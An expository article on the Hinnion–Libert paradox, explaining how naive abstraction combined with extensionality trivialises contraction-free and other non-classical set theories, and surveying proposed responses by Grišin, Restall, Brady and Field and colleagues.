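# The Hinnion–Libert Paradox: Naive Comprehension, Extensionality and Triviality

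## Naive sets, Curry's paradox and logics without contraction

The Hinnion–Libert paradox concerns set theories in which every condition defines a set and sets with the same members are identical. If such a theory also allows identical things to replace each other in any statement, it becomes trivial, meaning that it proves every sentence of its language. Logicians have known related paradoxes for more than a century and have learned to block many of them by weakening the logic of "not" or of "if … then". The Hinnion–Libert argument uses neither, so many of those repairs do not block it. Roland Hinnion and Thierry Libert published the underlying construction in 2003, in a paper on a restricted set theory in classical logic. Later authors, especially the logician Greg Restall, used it against non-classical theories.

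### The two naive principles

Abstraction is the principle that every condition defines a set. Take the condition "x lives in Lisbon". Abstraction supplies the set {x : x lives in Lisbon}, and Ana is a member of it exactly when Ana lives in Lisbon. In general, with ∈ for "is a member of",

a ∈ {x : φ(x)} if and only if φ(a).

The expression {x : φ(x)} is a term of the language that names the set, and it may occur inside further conditions. A weaker principle, comprehension, guarantees only that a set with the right members exists, without naming it. The difference matters because the Hinnion–Libert construction places such names inside one another.

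The second idea is extensionality, the principle that sets with the same members are identical. Saturday and Sunday are the days of the weekend and also the days whose English names begin with S, so the set of weekend days and the set of S-days are the same set. The rule form of extensionality applies only when we have proved in a theory that two sets have the same members. The stronger axiom form also applies when we merely assume this in the course of an argument. Substitution of identicals lets us infer φ(b) from a = b and φ(a), so if the set of weekend days has two members, so does the set of S-days.

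Properties, by contrast, can differ even when the same things have them. Being a weekend day and having a name that begins with S are different properties, even though the same two days have both. If a country moved its weekend to Friday and Saturday, Friday would have the first property but not the second. A theory with abstraction but no extensionality allows such distinctions, so Field, Lederman and Øgaard (2017), in *Prospects for a Naive Theory of Classes*, call it a naive theory of properties. They call it a naive theory of classes only when extensionality is added. They state extensionality as the rule that if a and b have the same members, then a and b belong to the same classes. Given abstraction, this rule is enough for substitution. Suppose that a and b have the same members and that φ(a). Then a belongs to {x : φ(x)}, so b belongs to it too, and therefore φ(b).

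### From Russell to Curry

In classical logic abstraction is inconsistent on its own, without any help from extensionality. Russell's paradox takes three lines:

1. Let r = {x : x ∉ x}, the set of everything that is not a member of itself.
2. By abstraction, r ∈ r if and only if r ∉ r.
3. Hence r ∈ r and r ∉ r, and in classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence.

Line 3 does not need the law of excluded middle, which says that either r ∈ r or r ∉ r. Assume r ∈ r. Line 2 then gives r ∉ r, which contradicts the assumption, so r ∉ r holds without any assumption. Line 2 then gives r ∈ r. Terui (2026) recounts in *On the Consistency of Naive Set Theories over Substructural and Fuzzy Logics* that Alonzo Church built a system in 1932 that kept abstraction and restricted excluded middle, and that it was almost immediately found to be inconsistent.

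Mainstream mathematics gave up abstraction and limited the conditions that define sets. Among theories that stay closer to the naive idea, *A metric set theory with a universal set* (2023) distinguishes two common strategies, which are to weaken the principle and keep classical logic, or to keep the full principle and weaken the logic. A natural first step in the second strategy is to adopt a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. The set r is then both a member of itself and not a member of itself, which is odd, but the contradiction does not spread to the rest of the theory.

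Haskell Curry found in 1942 that this is not enough. Curry's version concerned properties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) traces the version for sets to Frederic Fitch's 1952 logic textbook. Let p be any sentence, such as "all numbers are prime", and let c = {x : x ∈ x → p}, the set of things that are members of themselves only if p.

1. Assume c ∈ c.
2. Then c ∈ c → p, from 1 by abstraction.
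3. So p, from 1 and 2 by modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B). **Here the assumption c ∈ c does duty twice**, once as line 1 itself and once as the source of line 2.
4. Since p followed from the assumption, c ∈ c → p holds without it.
5. So c ∈ c, from 4 by abstraction.
6. So p, from 4 and 5 by modus ponens.

The derivation therefore proves that all numbers are prime, and it would prove any other sentence put for p. None of its six lines uses negation, so changing only the rules for negation does not block it. Peter Geach concluded in 1955 that adopting a system with "a queer sort of negation" is not enough, and that anyone who wants to keep naive classes must modify the rules for "if". Arthur Prior added in the same year that Russell's paradox itself needs only those features of negation that negation shares with implication. If p is the absurd sentence ⊥, then "c ∈ c → ⊥" amounts to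 "c ∉ c" in many logics, and Curry's set becomes Russell's.

### Using an assumption once

Line 3 is the suspect step. To state it precisely, logicians write inferences as sequents. The sequent A, B ⊢ C means that C follows from the assumptions A and B together, and ⊢ C means that C is provable without assumptions. The assumptions on the left form a multiset, which Murzi and Rossi (2020), in *Non-contractability and Revenge*, explain as a set in which repetitions count, so [a, a] and [a] differ, although {a, a} and {a} are the same set. The contraction rule lets us infer A, B ⊢ C from A, A, B ⊢ C, so an assumption used twice counts as used once. A contraction-free logic lacks this rule, and each assumption in it can be used at most once.

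Money gives a rough picture of how contraction could fail. If one euro buys a coffee and one euro buys a tea, it does not follow that one euro buys both. Truths may not be like euros in this respect, since people do not ordinarily think that a fact is used up when someone reasons from it. The philosopher Lionel Shapiro says the challenge for those who reject contraction is to make intuitive sense of how it could fail.

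The formal effect on Curry's argument is easy to see. Abstraction gives c ∈ c ⊢ c ∈ c → p. One application of modus ponens, with a second copy of the assumption, gives

c ∈ c, c ∈ c ⊢ p.

Contraction would turn this into c ∈ c ⊢ p, and lines 4 to 6 would follow. Without contraction there are two ways to continue, and both fail. Discharging one copy of the assumption yields c ∈ c ⊢ c ∈ c → p, which was the starting point. Discharging both yields ⊢ c ∈ c → (c ∈ c → p), but abstraction requires c ∈ c → p to give c ∈ c. The repeated use of line 4 at the end of the original derivation does not need contraction, because line 4 rests on no assumption and its proof can be written out again.

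Hartry Field and Jc Beall keep the rule of contraction but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reject the next step, from line 3 to line 4. In their theories, deriving p from c ∈ c does not always establish the conditional c ∈ c → p. Others reject modus ponens at line 6.

A conditional can also lack contraction while another connective definable in the same language obeys it. The standard example is the three-valued logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, with values 0, ½ and 1. In it A → B has value 1 if A's value is no greater than B's, and otherwise 1 minus the value of A plus the value of B. Curry's set with ⊥ for p causes no problem here, because c ∈ c can take the value ½. But the set d = {x : x ∈ x → (x ∈ x → ⊥)} does cause one. Abstraction requires d ∈ d to have the same value as d ∈ d → (d ∈ d → ⊥). If d ∈ d has value 1, the double conditional has value 0, and if d ∈ d has value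 ½ or 0, the double conditional has value 1, so no value meets the requirement. This happens because "A → (A → B)", taken as a single connective, obeys contraction even though the plain arrow does not, as Moh Shaw-Kwei noticed in 1954.

Restall (1993), in *How to be Really Contraction Free*, proved that any logic of a simple kind with finitely many values and a conditional fails to support naive sets. With infinitely many values, d ∈ d can take the value ⅔, but this does not prove the whole theory consistent. Richard White published a consistency proof in 1979, but Terui later found a gap in it and still listed the question as open in 2026.

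Restall also conjectured that a logic would be safe if no connective definable in it obeyed contraction. Two graduate students at Monash University, one of them Susan Rogerson, disproved the conjecture in 1997. *Routes to Triviality* (Restall and Rogerson 2004) characterises a large class of principles that trivialise naive class theory, many of them unrelated to contraction. The failure of Curry's six-line derivation in a given logic is therefore weak evidence that the logic is safe, since some other derivation may succeed. A defender of abstraction needs a proof that there is no derivation of triviality.

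### Grišin's consistency proof

Such a proof exists for one important logic, classical logic without contraction, also known as affine logic. This logic supports abstraction for every condition. Fitch had pointed to contraction's role in the paradoxes in 1936, and V. N. Grišin studied set theory without the rule in papers published in Russian in 1974 and 1981. Grishin (1982), *Predicate and set-theoretic calculi based on logic without contractions*, is the English translation of the second.

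Shirahata's *Fixpoint theorem in linear set theory* (1999) presents Grišin's abstraction principle as two rules. The first introduces a membership statement on the right of a sequent: from Γ ⊢ φ(a), one may infer Γ ⊢ a ∈ {x : φ(x)}, where Γ is any collection of assumptions. The second introduces it on the left: from φ(a), Δ ⊢ C, one may infer a ∈ {x : φ(x)}, Δ ⊢ C.

The consistency proof centers on a further rule called cut, which lets a proof use a lemma. If Γ ⊢ A and A, Δ ⊢ C, then Γ, Δ ⊢ C. The lemma A is dropped from the conclusion, whereas every other rule leaves at least one formula in the sequent it produces. If the theory could prove the absurd sentence ⊥, it could also derive the empty sequent, which has nothing on either side of ⊢, because a basic rule refutes ⊥. Only a cut could produce the empty sequent, so a proof without cuts cannot end in it. If everything provable can be proved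 without cuts, then the theory does not prove ⊥ and is therefore consistent and non-trivial.

Suppose a proof cuts on the lemma a ∈ {x : φ(x)}, which the right-hand rule introduces in one half of the proof and the left-hand rule introduces in the other. Both halves contain φ(a) one step earlier, so one can remove this cut by deleting the two introductions and cutting on φ(a) instead. If the halves had sizes m and n before the introductions, this reduces the size of the proof from m + n + 2 to m + n.

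In ordinary logic, the usual argument that this process ends is that the lemmas become simpler each time. Terui stresses that with abstraction they may not. A cut on c ∈ c, for example, is replaced by a cut on c ∈ c → p, which is longer and contains c ∈ c again. The only remaining measure is the size of the proof. Without contraction the size decreases, so the process must stop. But if one half of the proof used contraction to merge two copies of the lemma, removing the cut would require two copies of the lemma's own proof, and the whole proof could grow. Curry's derivation involves this kind of duplication, and a few reductions lead back to the original proof, so the process never ends.

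Some rules, however, have two premises that share the same assumptions, such as the rule that proves "A and B" from Γ ⊢ A and Γ ⊢ B. Moving a cut above such a rule copies the lemma's proof into each branch. Terui handles this by counting only the larger branch when measuring the proof's size. Nicolai, Piazza and Tesi (2022), in *Non-contractive logics, paradoxes, and multiplicative quantifiers*, use a similar measure for Grišin's system to repair and simplify an earlier argument by Andrea Cantini. The proof uses nothing stronger than ordinary induction on the natural numbers.

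Russell's set r therefore exists in Grišin's theory without making it inconsistent. Each of r ∈ r and r ∉ r implies the other, but the theory never proves both. Shirahata showed that the theory is still strong enough to represent every total recursive function by a term. These are roughly the functions that a computer program can calculate for all inputs.

As a theory of sets, though, it is very poor. One can define t = u to mean that u belongs to every set that t belongs to, and this relation obeys substitution. But Terui reports, for a close relative of Grišin's system, that t = u is provable only when t and u are exactly the same expression. The theory cannot prove that t ∪ u, the set of things in t or in u, equals u ∪ t, although it proves that the two have the same members. Nicolai and colleagues therefore suggest "property theory" as a better name for Grišin's system.

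Extensionality would supply the missing identities. But the consistency proof covers only the rules listed above, and adding a rule can invalidate such a proof. Crabbé's *Une élimination des coupures ne tolérant pas l'extensionnalité* (2005) gives a set-theoretic calculus in which every cut can be removed until a rule for extensionality is added. Can a logic without contraction include both extensionality and abstraction and still avoid triviality?

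## The Hinnion class and the proof of triviality

Grišin's theory of naive comprehension proves every sentence once we add extensionality. One proof of this uses a class that comes from work on classical set theory.

### From positive set theory to non-classical logic

Paul Gilmore studied theories that keep classical logic and allow abstraction only for positive formulas, those without negation or a conditional. This rules out the usual definitions of Russell's and Curry's sets. In *The consistency problem for positive comprehension principles* (1989), Forti and Hinnion credited Gilmore with showing that a theory of this kind is consistent without extensionality and inconsistent with it. Cantini (2008), in *Naive abstraction and truth*, dates the inconsistency to 1967 and places it in theories whose conditions may contain the identity sign. Cantini also lists a 1999 theorem that the inconsistency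 arises even when the conditions contain no quantifiers ("all", "some"). Hollander (2012), in *Intensional Positive and Paradoxical Set Theory*, points out that the model Gilmore used to prove consistency never really identifies two sets. Identity in that model is sameness of expression, much as in Grišin's theory.

Hinnion and Libert (2003), in *Positive abstraction and extensionality*, proved that positive abstraction is consistent with extensionality only if one drops the identity sign from the language. In *Assertion, Denial and Non-classical Theories*, a chapter drafted in 2008 and published in 2013, Restall traces the class behind the paradox to page 831 of their paper. He replaced their absurd sentence ⊥ with an arbitrary sentence p. The 2003 result concerns the conditions that a classical set theory can admit, whereas Restall used the class against theories that admit every condition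 and weaken the logic instead.

### Russell's set without "not"

The Hinnion class is

H = {x : {y : x ∈ x} = {y : p}}.

The two inner terms look odd because y does not occur in their conditions. At least in classical logic, such a set contains either everything or nothing. For example, {y : Lisbon is in Portugal} contains everything, since the condition holds whatever y is, and {y : Lisbon is in Spain} contains nothing. Likewise, {y : x ∈ x} contains everything if x is a member of itself and nothing if it is not.

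Now let p be ⊥, so that {y : ⊥} is empty. The set of weekend days is not a day, so it is not a member of itself. If x is this set, {y : x ∈ x} is also empty. By extensionality it is then identical to {y : ⊥}, so the set of weekend days belongs to H. The set of all sets, by contrast, is a member of itself. If x is the set of all sets, {y : x ∈ x} contains everything, so it differs from the empty set, and x does not belong to H. In general, x belongs to H exactly when x is not a member of itself. H is therefore Russell's set, defined using identity instead of negation.

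This matters for paraconsistent logics because the definition of H does not contain the theory's negation sign, so a weak reading of that sign has no effect on it. Given extensionality, the identity means that x ∈ x is equivalent to absurdity, or to p in the version for an arbitrary p. This makes H a close relative of Curry's set, though its definition contains no arrow.

### Restall's derivation

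Restall's sequents may have several formulas on the right. The sequent A ⊢ B, C means that it is a mistake to assert A and deny both B and C, so we can read the comma on the right as "or". The derivation uses extensionality, substitution of identicals, cut, the axiom A ⊢ A, and the two rules for abstraction. It also uses weakening, which lets us add any formula to either side of a sequent.

Let E abbreviate the identity {y : H ∈ H} = {y : p}. E is the condition for H to belong to itself, so abstraction lets us exchange H ∈ H and E. The first half of the proof shows that p follows from H ∈ H.

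1. H ∈ H ⊢ x ∈ {y : H ∈ H}, by abstraction.
2. x ∈ {y : p} ⊢ p, by abstraction.
3. x ∈ {y : H ∈ H}, E ⊢ p, from 2 by substitution, since E identifies the two sets.
4. H ∈ H, E ⊢ p, from 1 and 3 by cut.
5. H ∈ H ⊢ p, from 4 by putting H ∈ H for E.

The second half shows that H is a member of itself unless p holds anyway.

6. x ∈ {y : H ∈ H} ⊢ x ∈ {y : p}, p, from 5 by abstraction and weakening.
7. x ∈ {y : p} ⊢ x ∈ {y : H ∈ H}, p, from p ⊢ p by abstraction and weakening.
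8. ⊢ E, p, from 6 and 7 by extensionality.
9. ⊢ H ∈ H, p, from 8 by abstraction.
10. ⊢ p, from 5 and 9 by cut.

Since p was arbitrary, the theory is trivial. No line contains a negation, a conditional or a quantifier. Restall stresses that the use of substitution is also modest, since line 3 requires only the principle that identical sets have the same members.

Line 5, however, hides a contraction. Putting H ∈ H for E in line 4 yields

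H ∈ H, H ∈ H ⊢ p,

with the assumption twice on the left. Restall treats premises as sets rather than multisets, and so writes H ∈ H once. The same thing happens on the right in line 10, where the cut leaves p twice.

Restall uses sets because, if a sequent records which assertions and denials clash, asserting something twice should be no different from asserting it once. But this is an argument for contraction, and those who reject contraction will dispute it. It does not support Restall's claim that the paradox is independent of the debate about contraction. As the derivation stands, a defender of Grišin's logic can accept lines 1 to 4 and reject the next step, just as with Curry's paradox.

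### One identity yields two

The defender's reply fails because the repeated assumption is equivalent to an identity, and identities obey contraction even in logics that lack it as a general rule. The proof uses a connective ⊗, where A ⊗ B means "both A and B, each used once". To prove A ⊗ B, we divide our assumptions into two parts, then prove A from one and B from the other. To reason from A ⊗ B, we take A and B as two separate assumptions. In a contraction-free logic, A does not generally entail A ⊗ A, because each assumption can be used only once.

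For given a and b, let φ(x) be the condition (a = x) ⊗ (a = x).

1. ⊢ (a = a) ⊗ (a = a), because a = a is provable without assumptions and we can prove it twice. This is φ(a).
2. a = b, φ(a) ⊢ φ(b), by substitution.
3. a = b ⊢ (a = b) ⊗ (a = b), from 1 and 2 by cut.

So a single assumption a = b yields two copies of itself, and whatever follows from two copies follows from one. The second step is decisive because x occurs twice in φ(x), and substitution replaces both occurrences using only one identity.

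Terui (2004) states this result in *Light Affine Set Theory* for a naive set theory whose provably total functions are exactly those computable in polynomial time, and notes that the result also holds in Grišin's theory. Grišin's theory defines identity through membership and derives substitution from abstraction, so someone who accepts it cannot avoid the result by rejecting a separate axiom about identity.

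We can now repair Restall's derivation. Let p be ⊥, so that E is the identity {y : H ∈ H} = {y : ⊥}.

1. H ∈ H, E ⊢ ⊥, which is Restall's line 4 and needs no contraction.
2. E, E ⊢ ⊥, by putting E for H ∈ H.
3. E ⊢ ⊥, because identities contract.
4. H ∈ H ⊢ ⊥, by abstraction.
5. So {y : H ∈ H} has no members. Neither has {y : ⊥}, so the two sets have the same members.
6. ⊢ E, by extensionality.
7. ⊢ ⊥, from 3 and 6 by cut.

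Step 6 needs only the rule form of extensionality, since step 5 proves with no open assumptions that the sets have the same members. Choosing ⊥ for p helps here. With an arbitrary p, Restall's line 8 proves only "E or p", and the plain rule form does not cover a proof with that extra alternative. When p is ⊥, the alternative disappears, because ⊥ adds nothing on the right of a sequent. The final proof of ⊥ is enough for triviality, since ⊥ entails every sentence. The steps do not need weakening, so giving up that rule as well would not block the proof.

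Unlike Restall's derivation, which contains no connectives, the repaired one contains ⊗. It also needs a stronger form of substitution, which must apply to the condition φ(x) and must work under an assumption, because E is still an open assumption when we copy it. Restall's claim about contraction is therefore correct only for theories that have a connective like ⊗ and allow substitution of this strength. Grišin's theory meets both requirements.

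### Two empty sets

The first five steps of the repaired proof do not use extensionality, so they are theorems of Grišin's theory. Step 3 shows that {y : H ∈ H} and {y : ⊥} are not identical, and step 5 shows that neither has any members. The theory therefore contains two different empty sets, which are a counterexample to extensionality.

Cantini gives another counterexample, which does not use the Hinnion class. Grišin's theory allows a set to occur in its own defining condition, so there is a set g such that

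x ∈ g if and only if (x = g) ⊗ (x = ∅),

where ∅ is the empty set. Suppose that g had a member x. That member would be identical to both g and ∅, so g would be identical to ∅ and could not have a member. Hence g is empty. Now suppose that g = ∅. Then ∅ satisfies the condition, because it is identical to g and to itself, so ∅ belongs to g and g is not empty after all. Hence g is empty but is not identical to ∅. Both halves of the argument use an identity more than once, which is legitimate because identities contract.

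If we then add extensionality, the two empty sets must be identical and the theory collapses. Nicolai and colleagues likewise report that adding extensionality makes Grišin's theory inconsistent. The finding predates the Hinnion–Libert paper, since Field and colleagues cite a 1995 discussion by Shirahata, along with a 2003 one by Cantini.

### Extensionality as an axiom restores contraction

The axiom form of extensionality, which also applies under assumptions, has a more sweeping effect. With weakening, it makes every sentence A equivalent to an identity:

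A if and only if {y : A} = {y : ⊤},

where ⊤ is a sentence that is always provable, so that {y : ⊤} contains everything.

For the left-to-right direction, we assume A. Everything in {y : A} is in {y : ⊤}, because everything is in {y : ⊤}. Everything in {y : ⊤} is in {y : A}, because we have assumed A; weakening lets us ignore the premise that the thing is in {y : ⊤}. The two sets therefore have the same members, so they are identical by the axiom form of extensionality. The argument uses A only once, to show that everything in {y : ⊤} is in {y : A}.

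For the right-to-left direction, assume that the sets are identical. Let x be any object. Then x belongs to {y : ⊤}, so by substitution it belongs to {y : A}, and by abstraction A holds.

Since identities contract and every sentence is equivalent to one, every sentence contracts. Any sentence A entails its identity, which yields two copies of itself, and each copy yields A. This restores the rule that Grišin removed, so Curry's six-line derivation again proves every sentence. Cantini mentions this argument as the alternative to the one with g.

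The result fits Grishin's 1982 announcement that removing contraction from a set theory does not change what the theory can derive if it contains "certain natural axioms". Extensionality has this effect because it implicitly reintroduces contraction, which is why Grishin's consistency proof could not simply be extended.

The rule form does not give the equivalence directly, because A is only an assumption when we show that {y : A} and {y : ⊤} have the same members. The proof using the Hinnion class avoids this limitation. It uses contraction only for the sentence H ∈ H, which is equivalent to an identity by abstraction alone.

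### Łukasiewicz's logic

Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic is stronger than the contraction-free logics discussed so far, and whether abstraction is consistent in it remains open. Field and colleagues credit White (1979), in *The consistency of the axiom of comprehension in the infinite-valued predicate logic*, with showing that adding an axiom of extensionality makes the theory inconsistent. The gap in White's consistency proof does not affect this result, because Łukasiewicz's logic, as Terui explains, extends a contraction-free logic with further axioms and so proves everything in the argument above.

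We can locate the clash by calculating values. Let p be ⊥ and let v be the value of H ∈ H. Suppose first that the value of an identity is the degree to which the two sets agree in their members. Then E, which compares {y : H ∈ H} with the empty set, has value 1 − v. Abstraction requires H ∈ H and E to have the same value, so v = 1 − v, which holds when v = ½. On this supposition, H causes no more trouble than Curry's set with ⊥ for p, whose membership in itself also has value ½.

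But in this logic the value of A ⊗ B is the sum of the two values minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. If E has value ½, then E ⊗ E has value 0, so E does not entail E ⊗ E. An identity with value ½ violates substitution. An identity E obeys substitution only if its value is no greater than that of E ⊗ E, which holds only for the values 0 and 1.

H ∈ H is equivalent to an identity, so it must also have value 0 or 1. If the value is 0, {y : H ∈ H} is completely empty, so extensionality gives E the value 1. If the value is 1, {y : H ∈ H} contains everything, so E has value 0. In both cases E and H ∈ H have different values, which contradicts abstraction. Intermediate values avoid the contradiction for Curry's set, but they do not help with H because identity statements cannot take them.

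Field and colleagues say White's result is perhaps unsurprising, since abstraction in this logic was already ω-inconsistent without extensionality. Roughly, an ω-inconsistent theory proves for each number separately that it has some property, but also proves that not every number has it. This is a serious defect in a theory of arithmetic, but it does not by itself make the theory trivial.

They trace the failure of Grišin's theory to a feature of its conditional instead. Grišin's logic lets us infer B → (A → C) from A → (B → C), so the order of the two conditions does not matter. Written with arrows, the proof that identities contract uses a special case of this freedom. Substitution gives

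a = b → (φ(a) → φ(b)),

and since φ(a) is provable, we drop it from the middle to obtain a = b → φ(b). According to Field and colleagues, Øgaard proved in 2014 that the rule behind this step, which infers A → C from A → (B → C) and B, is by itself enough to make a naive class theory trivial. They therefore look for logics without that rule, and the logics they study keep the structural rule of contraction that Grišin gave up.

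## Which premise to give up

### Extensionality

Dropping extensionality leaves a naive theory of properties, and several known logics support one. Field and colleagues observe that finding such a logic is essentially the same task as finding one for naive truth, so results about truth carry over. Abstraction supplies the pair of a and b, the union of a, and the power set of a, because each consists of the things that meet some condition. It yields every axiom of ZF, the standard set theory, except extensionality and foundation, the axiom that excludes sets that belong to themselves. But less follows from these axioms than usual, because the logic is weaker.

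A property theorist who wants to recover some identities cannot, in many logics, even identify properties whenever the theory proves that they have the same instances, because the paradox needs only this rule form of extensionality. In a theory that Field published in 2008, {x : ⊥} and {x : ⊤ → ⊥} provably have the same instances, but they cannot be identical, because the second definitely has the property of being indiscernible from {x : ⊤ → ⊥} and the first does not. Field and colleagues do not find this devastating, since there are independent reasons to distinguish properties more finely. Standefer, French and Restall (2020), in *Proofs and Models in Naive Property Theory*, examine how the identity of properties might relate to different notions of equivalence.

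Giving up extensionality is a greater loss for sets. Most people call two sets identical because they have the same members, so a theory without extensionality describes something other than sets.

### Identity inside definitions

The Hinnion class also needs an identity sign inside a definition. A theory can keep both classical logic and extensionality if it limits such definitions. Libert (2008), in *Positive Abstraction and Extensionality Revisited*, sets out which limits suffice when the defining conditions are positive:

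| Principle for positive conditions | Identity sign in conditions | Consistent with extensionality |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | no | yes |
| Comprehension | yes | yes |
| Abstraction | no | yes |
| Abstraction | yes | no |

Thoralf Skolem proved the consistency of comprehension without identity in the early 1960s, and Forti and Hinnion added the identity sign in 1989. The last two rows show Hinnion and Libert's 2003 result and Gilmore's earlier one.

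Terms make the difference because they can hide a conditional. The condition {y : x ∈ x} = {y : ⊥} looks positive, but without terms it says that there is an empty set z such that, for every y, y ∈ z if and only if x ∈ x. The biconditional contains two conditionals, so the reworded condition is not positive and comprehension for positive formulas does not apply to it.

This trick does not depend on the odd inner terms of H, in which the variable y is vacuous. Buonaguidi and Nicolai's *Class Theory in HYPE* reproduces an older proof by Gilmore that uses more ordinary sets. To simplify it slightly, let τ be the set of all sets that belong to themselves. For any s, let A(s) = {x : x = τ and s ∈ x}, and let T = {s : A(s) = ∅}. The only possible member of A(T) is τ, and τ belongs to it exactly when T ∈ τ, that is, when T ∈ T. But T ∈ T holds exactly when A(T) is empty. So A(T) has a member if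 and only if it has none.

The two consistent theories at the center of the table differ greatly in strength. In Forti and Hinnion's models for comprehension with identity, the sets are the closed collections of a topological space, roughly those that contain all their own limits. The intersection and union of two closed collections are closed, but the complement of a closed collection usually is not, so the theory can allow "and" and "or" in definitions but not "not". With a suitable axiom of infinity, an extension of this theory can interpret ZF and more.

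Abstraction without identity is much poorer. Libert proves that if a set a belongs to c, then every set that includes a also belongs to c. Suppose instead that b includes a, that a ∈ c and that b ∉ c. For each x, let

σ(x) = {z : z ∈ a, or both x ∈ x and z ∈ b}.

If x ∈ x, then σ(x) has the same members as b, and otherwise it has the same members as a. By extensionality, σ(x) is therefore b in the first case and a in the second. Now let ρ = {x : σ(x) ∈ c}. A set x belongs to ρ exactly when σ(x) is a, that is, when x is not a member of itself. So ρ is Russell's set, and the supposition is false. The argument works like the one from H, but uses membership in c instead of an identity sign to distinguish a from b.

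It follows that a positive condition true of a set is true of all its supersets. Since the empty set is a subset of every set, any set that has it as a member has everything as a member, and no set has the empty set as its only member. Quantifiers also become redundant, because some set meets a positive condition exactly when the universal set does, and all sets meet it exactly when the empty set does. The theory retains some mathematics, since Libert finds a set with exactly n members for each number n, but the only one-member set in this series is the one whose member is the universal set.

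Buonaguidi and Nicolai find a similar choice in HYPE, Hannes Leitgeb's logic, which has an intuitionistic conditional and allows sentences to be both true and false, or neither. Curry's paradox arises there too, so they restrict the conditionals that can occur in definitions. Gilmore's proof refutes extensionality if definitions may contain identity. Without identity in definitions, the theory is consistent with a modified extensionality principle, under which x and y belong to the same sets if they agree both in what belongs to them and in what does not. But banning identity also removes the singleton {u : u = x}, and the usual axioms of pairing and infinity are hard to recover because they rely on singletons. Power sets are also a problem. Giving up extensionality instead makes the singletons available again.

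*Cardinality in a paraconsistent and paracomplete set theory* (2026) takes the more drastic approach of abandoning general comprehension and guaranteeing only that any part of a set is a set. Its theory keeps extensionality, in a logic with both gaps and contradictions. The collection picked out by Russell's condition is then provably not a set. This is standard set theory's solution in another logic, so the non-classical logic is no longer used to save the naive principles.

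### A weaker conditional

Ross Brady constructed theories with both abstraction for all conditions and extensionality, in work that began in 1983 and includes the 2006 book *Universal Logic*. In Brady's logics an assumption may be used repeatedly, and ⊥ follows from the assumption H ∈ H. But one cannot then assert H ∈ H → ⊥, just as in Field's and Beall's response to Curry. Extensionality applies to {y : H ∈ H} and {y : ⊥} only if H ∈ H and ⊥ are equivalent under →, so the proof cannot identify the two sets.

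Brady's models assign each sentence the value 0, ½ or 1 at each of a long series of stages. Every conditional has value 1 at the first stage, and keeps it only if its antecedent has never had a higher value than its consequent at an earlier stage. The values eventually stop changing, and the final ones determine what the theory accepts. Abstraction holds because a ∈ {x : φ(x)} has the same value as φ(a) at every stage. Extensionality holds because, if x ∈ a and x ∈ b have had the same value for every x at every stage, then so have a ∈ y and b ∈ y for every y.

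Field and colleagues simplify and extend this construction, but they argue that the resulting logics are too weak, mainly because they lack weakening for the conditional, the rule that infers A → B from B. For example, ¬(⊤ → ⊥), which denies that a trivial truth implies an absurdity, is valid in Brady's logic, but ⊤ → ¬(⊤ → ⊥) is not. At the first stage ⊤ → ⊥ has value 1, like every other conditional, so its negation has value 0. Later stages correct this, but by then the longer conditional has permanently lost the value 1.

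The theory proves that everything belongs to {x : ⊤} and that everything belongs to {x : ¬(⊤ → ⊥)}, yet it also proves that these classes do not have the same members. Field and colleagues argue that a principle hardly counts as extensionality if it fails to identify two universal classes. They add that mathematicians express "all A are B" with a conditional, and that in a logic without weakening this does not follow from "everything is B".

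Brady's restriction has intuitive support, since we would not infer "if I die in one minute, I'll eat dinner tonight" from "I'll eat dinner tonight". Field and colleagues reply that Brady's logic does not match this intuition, because it accepts the inference for ordinary sentences, such as the one about dinner, and rejects it in cases where both sentences are logical truths. To express "all A are B", Brady and four co-authors proposed a second conditional in 2006. That answers the complaint only if naive set theory remains non-trivial with the second conditional, and at least one such theory becomes trivial.

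Could a different logic keep weakening as well as both naive principles? Earlier triviality results for logics of this kind used a strong form of substitution, which infers a = b → φ(b) from φ(a). Anyone who thinks identity can be indeterminate has reason to reject this form. If φ(x) is "a is determinately identical to x", then φ(a) is true, and the principle implies that a and b are determinately identical if they are identical at all. Gareth Evans used a similar inference in 1978 to argue against vague identity.

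Øgaard then found a proof that avoids this principle, after Field and Lederman had drafted most of the paper. The theorem says that naive class theory is trivial if its conditional obeys

- modus ponens, and weakening in the form just described;
- prefixing and suffixing, which infer (C → A) → (C → B) and (B → C) → (A → C) from A → B;
- the axioms ⊥ → A and (⊤ → ⊥) → ⊥;
- the usual basic rules for "and" and "every".

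The proof writes a ≈ b for "a and b belong to the same sets" and uses ≈ in place of identity in the definition of H. Given φ(a), weakening yields ⊤ → φ(a), and abstraction yields a ≈ b → (φ(a) → φ(b)). Together they give

a ≈ b → (⊤ → φ(b)).

The axiom (⊤ → ⊥) → ⊥ makes the extra "⊤ →" harmless. Let K be {y : H ∈ H} and ∅ be {y : ⊥}.

1. H ∈ H ↔ K ≈ ∅, by abstraction.
2. K ≈ {y : K ≈ ∅}, from 1 by extensionality.
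3. K ≈ ∅ → (⊤ → ∅ ≈ {y : ∅ ≈ ∅}), from 2 by substitution.
4. ∅ ≈ {y : ∅ ≈ ∅} → ⊥, because the set on the right contains everything.
5. K ≈ ∅ → ⊥, from 3 and 4 and the axiom (⊤ → ⊥) → ⊥.
6. H ∈ H ↔ ⊥, from 1 and 5.
7. K ≈ ∅, from 6 by extensionality.
8. ⊥, from 5 and 7.

The key step is line 3, where a single use of K ≈ ∅ replaces both occurrences of K in line 2, as in the proof that identities contract.

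Brady's theories avoid the paradox because they lack weakening. Another option is to reject the axiom (⊤ → ⊥) → ⊥, but it follows from ¬(⊤ → ⊥) by weakening and contraposition (from A → B, infer ¬B → ¬A). Field and colleagues describe a version of Brady's logic that has weakening and both naive principles but not the axiom. This version has no ordinary negation, which they consider too great a loss, and they conclude that the prospects for naive class theory are dim.

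Their verdict depends on abstraction. If a theory has only comprehension, with no set terms to nest inside one another, nobody knows whether it can combine extensionality with a logic as strong as they want. There is some reason to hope it can, since replacing abstraction with comprehension restores consistency in positive set theory. But it is doubtful that a naive theorist can exclude set terms. If comprehension must hold however the language grows, we can name the sets it provides, apply it to conditions containing those names, and repeat until we have full abstraction again.

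### Contradictions without triviality

Restall's derivation from H has no contradiction as an intermediate step, so paraconsistency alone does not block it. Paraconsistent set theories that avoid the paradox do so through some other feature.

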